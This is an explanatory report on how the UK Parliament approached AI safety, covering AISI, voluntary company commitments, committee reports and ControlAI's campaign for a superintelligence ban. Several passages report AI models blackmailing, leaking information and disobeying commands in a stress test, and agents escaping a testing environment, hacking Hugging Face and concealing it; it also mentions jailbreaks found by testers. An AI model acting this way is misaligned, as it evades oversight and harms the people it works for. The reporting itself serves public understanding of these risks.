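# How national parliaments took up AI safety

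## What AI safety means and what a parliament can do about it

AI safety is work to prevent harm from artificial intelligence systems. For years researchers, the companies that build the systems and a few government testing bodies did nearly all of it, and legislators took little part. By the end of 2026 legislators were more involved, most visibly in Britain. Two parliamentary committees there had called for an AI law, an MP had introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligent AI, and on 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, read MPs a warning from the government's testers that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it.

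A law can require a company to address a harm that testing can only identify. In a Commons exchange reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds said that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had produced over 3 million sexualised images. She complained that the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests the most capable models, had not prevented them by analysing models before release. However, the company decides what to do about the findings of such tests. The minister had just pointed to the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which allows ministers to bring unregulated chatbots under legal requirements on illegal content. Once they do, a company has to comply whatever it thinks of the risk. But Rough (2026), in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing from October, noted that ministers had not yet used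 the Act's powers to make regulations on AI safety.

### The main terms

The British government defines "AI safety" broadly, as preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether accidental or deliberate. Rough explains that this includes both a diagnostic tool that works less well for minority ethnic patients and a chatbot that helps someone engineer a virus. Some researchers examine only whether the model itself is reliable, secure and does as instructed, while others hold that safety depends on where and how people use it. The bills and inquiries on frontier AI mostly deal with a narrower concern, severe harm from the most capable models through misuse or loss of control.

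Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Laws on frontier AI are hard to draft because a general-purpose model has no single use to regulate, and because a description that fits the leading models this year may fit dozens of ordinary ones the next. One common workaround is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a law's duties apply to a model.

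Superintelligence is AI that exceeds human abilities across most fields. It is still hypothetical, and definitions differ. A House of Lords Library briefing for a debate in January 2026 used a stricter test, describing an AI that could outcompete humans in all cognitive tasks. In a criminal statute, that difference could decide whether a company had broken the law.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The Lords Library distinguishes between passive and active loss of control, following the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which 30 countries commissioned. Passive loss of control occurs when people stop exercising proper oversight. The system's decisions may be too fast or too opaque to follow, people may trust automated decisions too readily, or competition may push organisations to automate more than they can supervise.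 In active loss of control, the AI system itself undermines the people in charge of it. Someone may have designed it to do so, or it may be misaligned, meaning that it behaves in ways that conflict with human intentions, for example because its developers specified its goal badly. In one stress test that the Library cites, AI models with harmless business goals in a simulated company resorted to blackmail, leaked sensitive information and disobeyed commands.

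When the Library wrote, experts agreed that existing systems could not undermine human control. An incident in the summer of 2026 made that harder to say without qualification. Rough recounts that during an internal evaluation, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped their testing environment, reached the internet, hacked the machine learning company Hugging Face and took steps to conceal what they had done. OpenAI could still investigate and report the incident, so it was a failure of containment rather than a full loss of control, but the agents did evade limits people had set for them, outside a simulation.

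The last term, recursive self-improvement, means AI building more capable AI with little or no human involvement. It matters for control because each round would leave people less time to check the next. AISI's directors raised it with Burnham in a November letter, which de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) made public the next day as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. The directors wrote that the prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months" (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). In a passage that Burnham read aloud, they said it was "highly uncertain" how far it would go (LBC, *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules*).

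Experts disagree widely about how likely severe harm is. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, in a post quoted in Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. Others doubt that superintelligence is possible, and the Lords Library found disagreement over when, if ever, active loss of control will become a significant risk. Sir Ken McCallum, head of the security service MI5, told an audience in October 2025 that he was not forecasting Hollywood scenarios but that it would be reckless to ignore the potential for harm. There are no past cases of superintelligence from which to calculate a probability, so a figure like Hubinger's is one informed person's judgement. Legislators have to decide whether to act while such judgements conflict.

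### Technical questions and legislative questions

Some of the questions legislators argue about are technical, such as what a model can do and whether a safeguard holds when a skilled attacker works at it for a day. Researchers can answer these by experiment, at least in part. Experiments can't answer the legislative questions of how much risk the public should bear, who decides that, who pays, and who can compel a company to do something it doesn't want to do.

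According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications*, a peer told the House of Lords that AISI had found ways round the guardrails of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos, before their launch. Some of these weaknesses could have let a user extract instructions for producing dangerous substances. Anthropic released the models regardless. The peer asked for a statutory power to delay or prevent such a launch, and the minister confirmed that AISI had tested both models beforehand.

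A test result alone does not settle whether a model should be released. AISI had found some form of bypass in every system it had tested by December 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, so a rule against releasing any model with a known bypass would have kept all of them off the market. The same announcement also reported progress. AISI's testers needed only minutes to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way of getting round a model's safety rules, in one generation of models, but several hours in a later one, roughly a 40-fold increase. Testers can measure that time, but someone else has to decide whether it is long enough, which depends on what the safeguard blocks, how much good the model would do, and who would suffer if the judgement proved wrong.

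AI companies told MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but they currently apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists ten gaps in British safeguards, argues that a government accountable to Parliament must decide how much risk is acceptable. Under the committee's proposal, ministers would set the limits, AISI would supply technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the limits. A legislature may also forbid something outright instead of setting a tolerable level of risk, as the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, would do.

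The question of who pays covers both preventing harm from AI and compensating for the damage it does. On prevention, the November Budget put another £500 million into frontier testing, AI-powered cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, according to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*. On damage, the Centre for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, has proposed making cloud computing firms legally liable for AI systems that escape human control while running on their hardware. It reasons that liable firms would look for such systems and find ways to shut them down. Lawmakers must decide whether a cloud firm should pay for failing to detect an escaped system, though engineers can tell them whether detection is possible.

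The two kinds of question overlap. Choosing which dangers to test for already reflects a view of what matters. De Zoete and Burnikell warned Burnham that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Such technical uncertainty raises the legislative question of whether a developer must prove its system safe before going ahead or the government must prove it dangerous before stepping in. Research may reduce the uncertainty in time. Until it does, the law decides who carries the burden of proof, and where there is no law, the burden falls on whoever wants to stop the developer.

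### What a parliament can do

Most of a parliament's instruments oblige someone to explain themselves. Only a few change anyone's legal duties.

The weakest is the question, which MPs and peers can put to ministers in the chamber or in writing. A minister has to reply but can say very little. In January 2026 a legislator asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI their latest models before release. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government gives no running commentary on models being tested (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A question in the chamber at least draws publicity. The Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, used Prime Minister's Questions to raise a report that Anthropic had withheld a model from AISI. Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security but said it could also help to keep people safe (AJ Bell, *UK PM acknowledges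 AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*).

Legislators can discuss a subject at greater length in a debate without a vote. MPs hold many of these debates in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber, and peers have a similar procedure called the question for short debate. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, secured one for 8 January 2026 on how the government was keeping advanced AI "safe and controllable". A minister has to attend and set out the government's position, which members can hold ministers to later, but the debate has no other effect.

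Select committees, cross-party groups that take evidence and report, can press harder because they can pursue a subject for months. They can call for witnesses and documents, and they do much of their work by letter. In September 2026 Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still sufficient after the Hugging Face incident. She gave him two weeks to reply and said she intended to publish his answer (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). But a committee cannot make the government agree, and access even to a public body can be slow. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that month that its July request to meet AISI had still not been confirmed after almost two months. By convention, ministers reply to a committee's report within about two months. The Joint Committee on Human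 Rights, whose members come from both Houses, called for an AI bill on 14 September, and the deadline passed without any government commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

A private member's bill is a draft law from a legislator who is not a minister. MPs have three ways to introduce one. Each session, 20 MPs win places in a ballot, and those near the top get priority on the few Fridays set aside for such bills. Under the Ten Minute Rule, an MP makes a speech of up to ten minutes in a prominent slot after question time, one opponent may speak for the same length of time, and the House then decides whether the bill can be introduced. An MP can also present a bill without a speech. Peers can introduce bills in the Lords. Few private members' bills become law, and Mondaq's commentary describes them as mostly a way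 to raise awareness and put pressure on the government. A bill introduced under the Ten Minute Rule is listed on the order paper but is not guaranteed time for its next stage.

Amendments to government bills have a better chance of becoming law, because the government wants the bill to pass and has already made time for it. An amendment must fall within the bill's scope, so a full AI regime can't be attached to an unrelated bill. In the Commons, a government with a majority can usually vote down amendments it dislikes. The Lords can hold out for longer by sending a bill back and forth between the Houses, a stage known as ping-pong. AI and copyright dominated that stage of the Data (Use and Access) Bill. Ministers also amend their own bills. Burnham's government promised an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would commit the government to reviewing whether the new rules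 should cover government services.

Parliament's strongest tool is the statute, a bill that both Houses have passed and the monarch has approved. Binding regulation, meaning duties set by law and enforced with penalties, requires a statute. A statute can impose duties directly, create a regulator, or give ministers the power to make detailed regulations later. Ministers may leave that last power unused, as they had with the AI provisions of the Crime and Policing Act.

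### Who controls the time

In Britain the government mostly decides which bills the Commons debates. Its business takes precedence at most sittings, with set days for the opposition, for backbenchers' debates and, on certain Fridays, for private members' bills. On those Fridays opponents can keep talking until the time for debate runs out, and a single MP can then block any bill left on the list by calling "object". A bill that spends public money, as one creating an AI regulator would, also needs a money resolution, which only a minister can propose. So an AI bill without government support may never reach a decisive vote, even if many MPs support it. A government with a solid majority that wants an AI law can expect to get one, perhaps with changes from the Lords.

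In the United States no single office has that much control. The president does not sit in Congress and cannot introduce a bill, while any member can. The chair of the relevant committee largely decides whether the bill gets a hearing and a vote there, and most bills go no further. Party leaders control what reaches the floor. In the Senate it normally takes 60 of the 100 senators to end debate on a bill, so a bare majority is seldom enough to pass one, although certain budget measures are exempt. Both chambers must pass the same text, and overriding a presidential veto takes a two-thirds vote in each. Supporters of a measure therefore often try to attach it to a bill that Congress feels it has to pass, such as the annual defence authorisation. A federal statute can also override state laws, which lawyers call preemption, and this gives some members a reason to want a federal AI law and others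 a reason to block one.

### What the AI Security Institute can and cannot do

AISI began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. It is a research organisation inside a government department. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* justified it mainly on the grounds that developers' own safety research followed no common standard and that only governments could run tests that depend on very sensitive national security knowledge. AISI's staff test models before and after release for their usefulness in cyber-attacks and in chemical and biological weapons, and for behaviour that could lead to loss of control. They also work on remedies. According to the Lords Library, a control team designs procedures such as having people audit whatever an AI monitor has flagged as suspicious, and an alignment team funds research into making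 systems follow human intentions with little supervision.

From early on, AISI avoided legislative questions. *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*, a 2024 commentary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, quotes AISI's position that it would not designate any system as "safe" or take responsibility for release decisions. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, likewise said when he announced the institute's new name that its staff were scientists and "not politicians – nor should they be" (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*).

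AISI has no statutory powers, so it cannot make a company hand over a model, report an incident, fix a weakness or delay a release. It relies on developers' voluntary commitments, which carry no legal penalty if broken. Britain's regulators cannot make up for this, because they lack the power to test AI systems before release or to prevent a release, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*.

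For some time that was enough to get AISI access to models before their release. Then Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving AISI prior access, although it had given access to similar American organisations. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which drew on the *Financial Times*, reported that AISI had never before missed the pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only the week before. By 25 September there were reports that both companies would withhold new models from AISI (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Doing so would not have broken any British law.

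In January 2025 the government had promised to put AISI on a statutory footing. The stated aim was to strengthen AISI's voluntary collaboration with developers, according to Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. A statute can make a body permanent and protect its remit without giving it any power to compel others. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, asked for a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models, set conditions for their release and intervene when it identified harm, as summarised in MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). When the Commons business committee reported that November, AISI's access to new models still depended on the companies' consent.

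## How AI risk was left to researchers and voluntary agreements

AISI depends on the companies' consent because ministers decided in 2023 to study the most capable models before regulating them. Until then, few legislators had urged a different approach. Parliamentary committees had examined AI at length, but mostly for its effects on jobs, privacy and fairness, and had not found a case for an AI law.

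### What Parliament discussed before 2023

In October 2016 the Commons Science and Technology Committee expressed concern about biased AI systems but said further study should come before regulation (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a 2025 history of British AI policy). The House of Lords appointed its own Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in June 2017. The committee's 2018 report, *AI in the UK*, is mostly about access to data, prejudice in algorithms, investment, skills, employment, schools and the health service. A chapter on risk covers legal liability, criminal misuse and autonomous weapons.

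The committee's members had also discussed superintelligence but thought the real risks of AI were "far more mundane, yet still pressing". Many of the AI researchers who gave evidence blamed Hollywood and the press for frightening people, and some witnesses complained that talk of superintelligence distracted from immediate problems. They feared a public backlash like the one against genetically modified crops. These witnesses had an interest in keeping the public calm. Other witnesses told the committee that researchers had themselves exaggerated what AI could do to win grants.

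The witnesses disagreed about regulation. Some thought existing law was enough, some wanted immediate action, and others preferred a staged approach, but the committee noted that few could say what a new law should contain. Jerry Fishenden, a visiting professor at the University of Surrey, pointed out that companies might stop calling their products AI to escape a law about AI. A law firm warned that a detailed statute could be almost out of date by the time it was enacted. Members heard the same worry about premature rules from a developer when they visited DeepMind, the London company Google had bought in 2014. The committee concluded that "blanket AI-specific regulation" would be inappropriate at that stage and that existing regulators should deal with AI in their own sectors. It also proposed a global summit on AI.

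Relying on sector regulators made sense given the AI systems that members saw in 2018. Those systems played arcade games, marked up medical scans or predicted demand for taxis, and a medical or transport regulator can judge a tool built for its own field. The approach works less well for general-purpose models, which don't fall under any one regulator.

British governments continued to leave AI risk to researchers and voluntary agreements. Boris Johnson raised the possibility of "pink-eyed terminators" at the United Nations in 2019, but no policy followed directly. The National AI Strategy of 2021 covered work on catastrophic risks only in a section near the end. In July 2022 ministers asked regulators to concentrate on high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical ones, and to regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself.

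### From the pause letter to Bletchley

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by early 2023 it had 100 million monthly users. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model. The signatories included Elon Musk, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the British technology entrepreneur Ian Hogarth. They also asked governments for new regulators, certification and liability rules.

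The government published its white paper a week later, on 29 March. It set out five principles, covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and people's ability to contest decisions. Existing regulators were to apply them without a new legal duty to do so, and a central team in government would coordinate the work and watch for new risks. Ministers acknowledged that the models behind products like ChatGPT might not fit this scheme, but they thought it premature to regulate those models specifically because that might stifle innovation and slow the adoption of AI.

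On 17 April the pause letter came up twice in the Commons. Paul Scully, a junior technology minister, answered a written question about it by noting doubts over some of the signatures and saying that the letter was not aimed at the UK in particular. According to Parallel Parliament, he also said that the white paper's plans for monitoring risk were in line with what the signatories wanted, but he did not take up the pause. In the chamber that day Damian Collins, a Conservative, cited the letter during a debate on data protection. He argued that companies should have to show that their systems were safe, rather than users having to prove afterwards that they had been harmed. In the transcript, Parallel Parliament's *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill* (2023), most of his examples came from social media, recruitment and insurance. He also briefly raised the prospect of weapons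 that make decisions faster than a human can respond, and suggested that governments might agree not to develop them.

The warnings soon came from the companies too. On 30 May the Centre for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's Sam Altman had asked for regulation at a US Senate hearing. All three company heads had also met the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, in May and argued that Britain could lead an international summit.

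The government then moved quickly, though not towards a law. *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), a report by the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, sets out the timeline. In April the government had given £100 million to a taskforce meant to build Britain's own AI capability and encourage the use of safe models. In June Sunak announced the summit and said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the government early access to their models for research and safety purposes. Hogarth, who had signed the pause letter, took charge of the taskforce. By September it had been renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce and was evaluating risks from the most capable models.

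In the House of Lords on 26 June, Lord Harries of Pentregarth asked what ministers were doing to reach a global agreement on regulating advanced AI. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, pointed to talks with other countries and the coming summit (Parallel Parliament, 2023).

A longer debate followed on 24 July (Parallel Parliament, 2023). Lord Ravensdale, an engineer and crossbencher (a peer who belongs to no party), opened it. He borrowed an argument from the economics of climate change that a bad enough outcome is worth spending heavily to prevent, even if it is unlikely. He applied this to the possible emergence of a superintelligence, and likened the danger to the Aztecs' first sight of Cortés's sails. He wanted the white paper's five principles put into law as a minimum, and a new public research organisation. But he said that nobody in the House was likely to have a fully worked-out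 plan, and that the government could not regulate what it did not adequately understand.

Other speakers disagreed about how seriously to take the extreme risks. Baroness Stowell of Beeston, a Conservative who chaired the Communications and Digital Committee, warned against letting "scaremongering about the future" distract from present opportunities and risks. Viscount Chandos thought the risk to humanity's existence should not be lightly dismissed as scaremongering, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023). Lord Browne of Ladyton, from Labour, asked how Sunak could shape an international legal framework when Britain's own was "still largely hypothetical". According to Akin Gump's *House of Lords Debates AI* (2023), Camrose replied that the government was putting guardrails in place and cited the white paper. The motion asked the House only to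 take note of the subject, so it did not require the government to change its plans.

Some early supporters of the cautious approach were losing patience with it. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, had chaired the 2018 committee that preferred to rely on existing regulators. In a 2023 speech quoted by Ritchie and colleagues, he complained that the white paper would amount to "toothless exhortation" by those regulators and would leave AI development unregulated where no regulator existed.

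Shortly before the summit, Sunak said that Britain would not rush to regulate AI, and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. He acknowledged that only the developers were testing frontier models, and said that the country should not rely on them "marking their own homework". He wanted the state to do some of the testing itself.

At the AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, 29 signatories, including the United States, China and the European Union, agreed the Bletchley Declaration. They recognised particular risks from frontier AI in areas such as cybersecurity and biotechnology, and the need for countries to cooperate on safety. Governments and developers agreed to work together on testing models, and an international panel was to report on the state of the science. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, turned the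 UK's Frontier AI Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute (AISI), with a budget of about £400 million to the end of the decade. None of this placed a legal duty on developers. Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology spokesman, called for binding requirements on the companies, and his party promised a law in its 2024 manifesto.

### The Lords report of February 2024

Three months after Bletchley, Stowell's committee published the results of its inquiry, for which it had heard 41 expert witnesses. It concluded that the government's attention was shifting too far towards "a narrow view of high-stakes AI safety" and recommended that ministers spend more effort on commercial opportunities and near-term harms.

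The committee noted that while building up the taskforce in 2023, the government had disbanded its AI Council, which promoted the wider use of AI, and the advisory board of its data ethics centre. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, told members that ministers had gone into a "tunnel of safety and security risks" and were neglecting skills, adoption by industry and support for disrupted sectors. The committee also argued that a country cannot lead on safety without a strong AI industry, because people learn many of the skills needed for safety work by building commercial models. It warned that if Britain fell behind, its best researchers might leave and it could depend on a few overseas companies.

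Government witnesses disputed this assessment. Dame Angela McLean, the chief scientific adviser, said the work remained balanced regardless of the public rhetoric, and the committee found programmes that supported her claim. Hogarth thought the national security problems were urgent enough to come first. Camrose admitted that the government's tone had veered between innovation and risk, but said the government had disbanded the advisory bodies because it needed to be more agile, not because it had lost interest in their work.

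The committee based its complaint about priorities on how unlikely it thought existential risks were. It was "almost certain" that these threats to human life across the world would not materialise within three years, and thought it highly likely that they would not within ten. Stowell was blunter in Research Live's *UK ‘too focused on safety’ in AI and LLM policy, says Lords* (2024), warning against missing opportunities out of caution over "far-off and improbable risks". She also suspected that established companies might use exaggerated predictions of disaster to get rules that would keep out smaller competitors and open-source developers.

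The expert evidence was less settled than those statements. Phil Blunsom, chief scientist at the AI company Cohere, saw no strong existential risk from large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Stuart Russell agreed that they did not lead directly to superintelligence, and said they still could not make and carry out long-term plans. But he could not say with any certainty that researchers would need more than 20 years to overcome such shortcomings. The Hugging Face incident followed within three years. It shows how quickly a reassuring technical limit can weaken, though it does not refute the committee's forecast about existential risk.

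The committee was more worried about catastrophic risks, which it defined on a smaller scale, giving indicative figures of more than 1,000 deaths or over £10 billion in damage. It thought these unlikely within three years but did not rule them out, and McLean confirmed that there were no agreed warning signs. The committee therefore asked for mandatory safety tests on high-risk models, and for powers to suspend the release of a model or recall it if it credibly threatened public safety.

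The committee also explained why voluntary agreements would not last. OpenAI's recent leadership crisis, in which the board dismissed Altman and took him back within days, had shown that the people who make agreements with a government can change suddenly. There were no testing agreements with Chinese companies, and the committee could find no clear legal power to make a company follow safety recommendations before a release. Yet it advised against extensive legislation aimed solely at large language models because the technology was too new, even though ministers would have needed a statute to obtain the powers it proposed. Even legislators who thought voluntary promises inadequate were therefore not yet ready to write a law to replace them.

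### What the companies promised in Seoul

Britain and South Korea obtained more voluntary promises at a second summit, which they co-hosted in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, among them OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

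The central idea was a threshold at which a severe risk from a model would become intolerable. Each company was to set its threshold in advance and say how it would stay below it. It was to assess its models against the threshold before release and, where appropriate, during training. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the company promised not to develop or deploy the model. It also had to name the people inside the company responsible for the commitments and be open about how it was keeping them.

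The commitment went further than the promises of 2023, because companies had now agreed that some models should never be released. But the companies set their own thresholds and did their own assessments. They had to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments took part, so a company could comply by saying that none did. Companies could also withhold information that was commercially sensitive or would increase risk if published, and no inspector had a right to see the underlying tests.

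A company that broke a voluntary agreement faced no fine and no order to stop. It might suffer bad publicity, lose customers or strengthen the case for a law, but only if somebody found out.

### Why the subject stayed technical

The arrangement lasted partly because few people in government could examine the models. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee wrote to ten regulators and found that the Equality and Human Rights Commission had no data scientists and no specialists in AI governance. The medicines regulator had the equivalent of one and a half governance specialists. Ofcom, the communications regulator, had 60 data scientists and machine learning experts but nobody dedicated to AI governance. The central team promised in the white paper had 23 staff, and eight months after publication an Ofcom director still did not know what form the team would take. Ministers built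 their expertise in frontier AI at AISI instead, so questions about frontier risk tended to go there too.

That expertise was of little use without models to examine, and the state could not easily build its own. Ravensdale told peers that the computing capacity planned for 2026 would let the whole British state train a single model on the scale of GPT-4, four years after OpenAI had done so. AISI therefore had to ask the companies for access. This worked well at first. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said he would have expected a government testing body to go badly wrong, but found that AISI moved as fast as a start-up and began large-scale tests as soon as it had access. His praise also shows that the company decided when the tests could start. An institute that depends on developers for access has a reason to avoid quarrels with them. The Lords committee worried about companies'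 influence over AISI and asked for stronger safeguards.

Legislators also feared repeating old mistakes by regulating too heavily or too late. The Lords committee cited the Red Flag Act of 1865, which required someone to walk in front of early motor vehicles waving a flag. It also cited seatbelts, which inventors had devised by 1885 but British drivers did not have to wear until 1983. Legislation could also be slow. One lawyer told the committee that the EU had begun work on its AI Act in 2019 and that the Act would not take effect until around 2025, whereas Sunak had announced access to three leading developers' models within months of ChatGPT's release.

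Each of these reasons for waiting made sense, but together they made it hard to know when to legislate. Ministers wanted to understand the models before writing a law, and they relied on the companies for the access they needed to do so. Because the models changed every few months, there was always something new that ministers did not yet understand. In February 2024 the government accepted that every country would eventually want binding rules for the most capable systems, but said its existing approach was enough for the time being.

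### How well the companies kept their promises

Most of the largest American developers kept the promise to publish a framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the Seoul summit, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon did so in time for the Paris summit. xAI published a draft in February 2025 and said it would release a revised version within three months, but did not do so until August.

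Companies were less reliably open about individual models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 but took about three weeks to publish its first account of the model's safety testing, which was too late for anyone to use the results to argue against the release. Google explained the delay by saying that the release was experimental.

Companies can also change their frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its own to say that it might adjust its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would announce any such change. The Seoul text did not rule out such a provision.

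The promise of early access lasted longer, until Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without showing it to AISI first. The launch is hard to reconcile with the spirit of Sunak's 2023 announcement, although he had not said which models the companies would share or how early. Parliament cannot easily find out how often similar launches have happened, because ministers decline to say which models AISI has received.

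It is even harder to judge whether any company has released a model that it should have held back under the Seoul commitments. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos although AISI had found ways to bypass their safeguards. But the commitments required Anthropic to hold a model back only if the remaining risk exceeded a limit that the company had set for itself, and the company also decided whether the risk exceeded that limit.

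## How campaign groups recruit legislators

By late 2024, campaigners were complaining that Labour had won an election after promising a law on the most powerful AI models but had not introduced a bill. ControlAI, a non-profit with staff in London, began asking MPs and peers, one at a time, to hold ministers to the promise.

Andrea Miotti runs the group, which dates from October 2023. He used to work at the AI safety company Conjecture, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. The group's early campaigns included one against deepfakes, but since the end of 2024 it has worked only on the risk that superintelligence causes human extinction. It wants an international ban on building superintelligence. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour compare its method to a sales funnel in their April 2026 funding plan, *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*.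 Staff move legislators from a cold email to a briefing, then to a signature, a public statement and some action in Parliament. Each step has a metric that even a new graduate can try to raise.

### From a cold email to a bill

ControlAI started with no contacts in Parliament. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez, who leads the campaign, described its first months. At first she looked for members already interested in AI, but this was slow, so she began writing to others as well. More of them agreed to meet than she expected. She wrote repeatedly to people who had not replied, because busy members tend to answer whatever is at the top of their inbox. She also tried to end each meeting by asking which colleague she should see next.

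A briefing takes about 45 minutes, and usually two ControlAI staff attend. Between 80 and 85% of the members she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using a chatbot for simple tasks such as getting help with a speech. MPs typically have three to five staff, who spend much of their time on constituency work, and some peers have none. Several members said they usually heard from technology firms about the benefits of AI.

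García Martínez starts by handing the legislator the one-sentence 2023 statement on extinction risk and letting them read the list of signatories, which includes the heads of the leading AI companies. If she opened with her own claim that AI could wipe out humanity, she would have to prove it on her own authority. She then explains why the signatories might be worried. Developers train these systems on data instead of writing them line by line, and understand little of what goes on inside them. She points out that bridge builders and drug companies have to demonstrate safety first, and asks why AI companies should not.

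Some members suspect the executives of exaggerating the danger to attract investment. She answers that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, left Google to speak about the risks, and that some company employees were willing to give up shares worth millions to do the same. One parliamentarian was confident that a company's board would stop a dangerous project. A staffer thought ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones". Others were fatalistic and asked how a country that could not keep suicide videos off the internet would manage something this powerful.

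At the end she asks the member to sign a statement. It notes that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority. It says specialised AI benefits growth and public services, but warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It then asks the government to deliver the binding regulation it promised. A legislator can sign it without supporting a ban or personally predicting extinction. Even so, the staffers and MPs who saw it first told ControlAI that nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction", but ControlAI kept the word.

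ControlAI then publicises the names of its signatories. When the total passed 100 in December 2025, the *Guardian* covered it, and City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* quoted Lord Goldsmith, a former environment minister, saying that governments were miles behind the companies. ControlAI also counts how often legislators it has briefed later mention extinction risk or the prevention of superintelligence in a speech, article or interview. One signatory, the Labour peer Lord Hunt, called for an international moratorium in February 2026. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, he named ControlAI among the organisations already demanding a prohibition.

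Halfway through one briefing, a parliamentarian interrupted to ask what he or she was supposed to do about the threat from AI. García Martínez later wrote in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that she has since tried to suggest next steps earlier. ControlAI advises members on debates, and it took credit for prompting two in the Lords in January 2026. It also helps draft amendments and bills. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who had signed the statement, drafted an amendment with ControlAI's input that would let ministers order data centres to shut down in an emergency, and 11 MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. ControlAI also prepared a full bill with help from parliamentary lawyers, presented it to Downing Street and advertised on its website for a legislator to introduce it. On 8 September Sobel introduced a bill that ControlAI had drafted to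 prohibit superintelligence.

### What the numbers amount to

Andrea Miotti wrote in *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (2026) that the British campaign began with cold outreach to all lawmakers. There are roughly 1,700, counting MPs, peers and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. By February 2026 García Martínez had held 140 introductory briefings, 126 with a parliamentarian present and 14 with staff alone, so about one legislator in 13 had attended one. Her sample was 42% MPs, 35% peers and 22% members of the devolved legislatures.

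In May 2025 García Martínez reported that one in three of the legislators she met had signed. ControlAI later put the figure at about one in two. If a third of the first 70 legislators signed, and half of all 126, then about seven in ten of the later meetings led to a signature, although some legislators from the early meetings may have signed later. García Martínez says the first ten supporters were the hardest to win, growth was then steady up to 40 or 50, and after that supporters began introducing colleagues and meetings became easier to get.

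The most detailed figures come from an evaluation that lgonza and a co-author posted in 2026 on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site. They reported that by 5 May 2026, 125 legislators had signed and ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings. Of the people who did not already support the campaign when their meeting began, 48.5% signed. Even if ControlAI had met a different legislator each time, 160 meetings at that rate would produce about 78 signatures. The other 47 or so must have come in another way, such as through an email or a colleague's recommendation.

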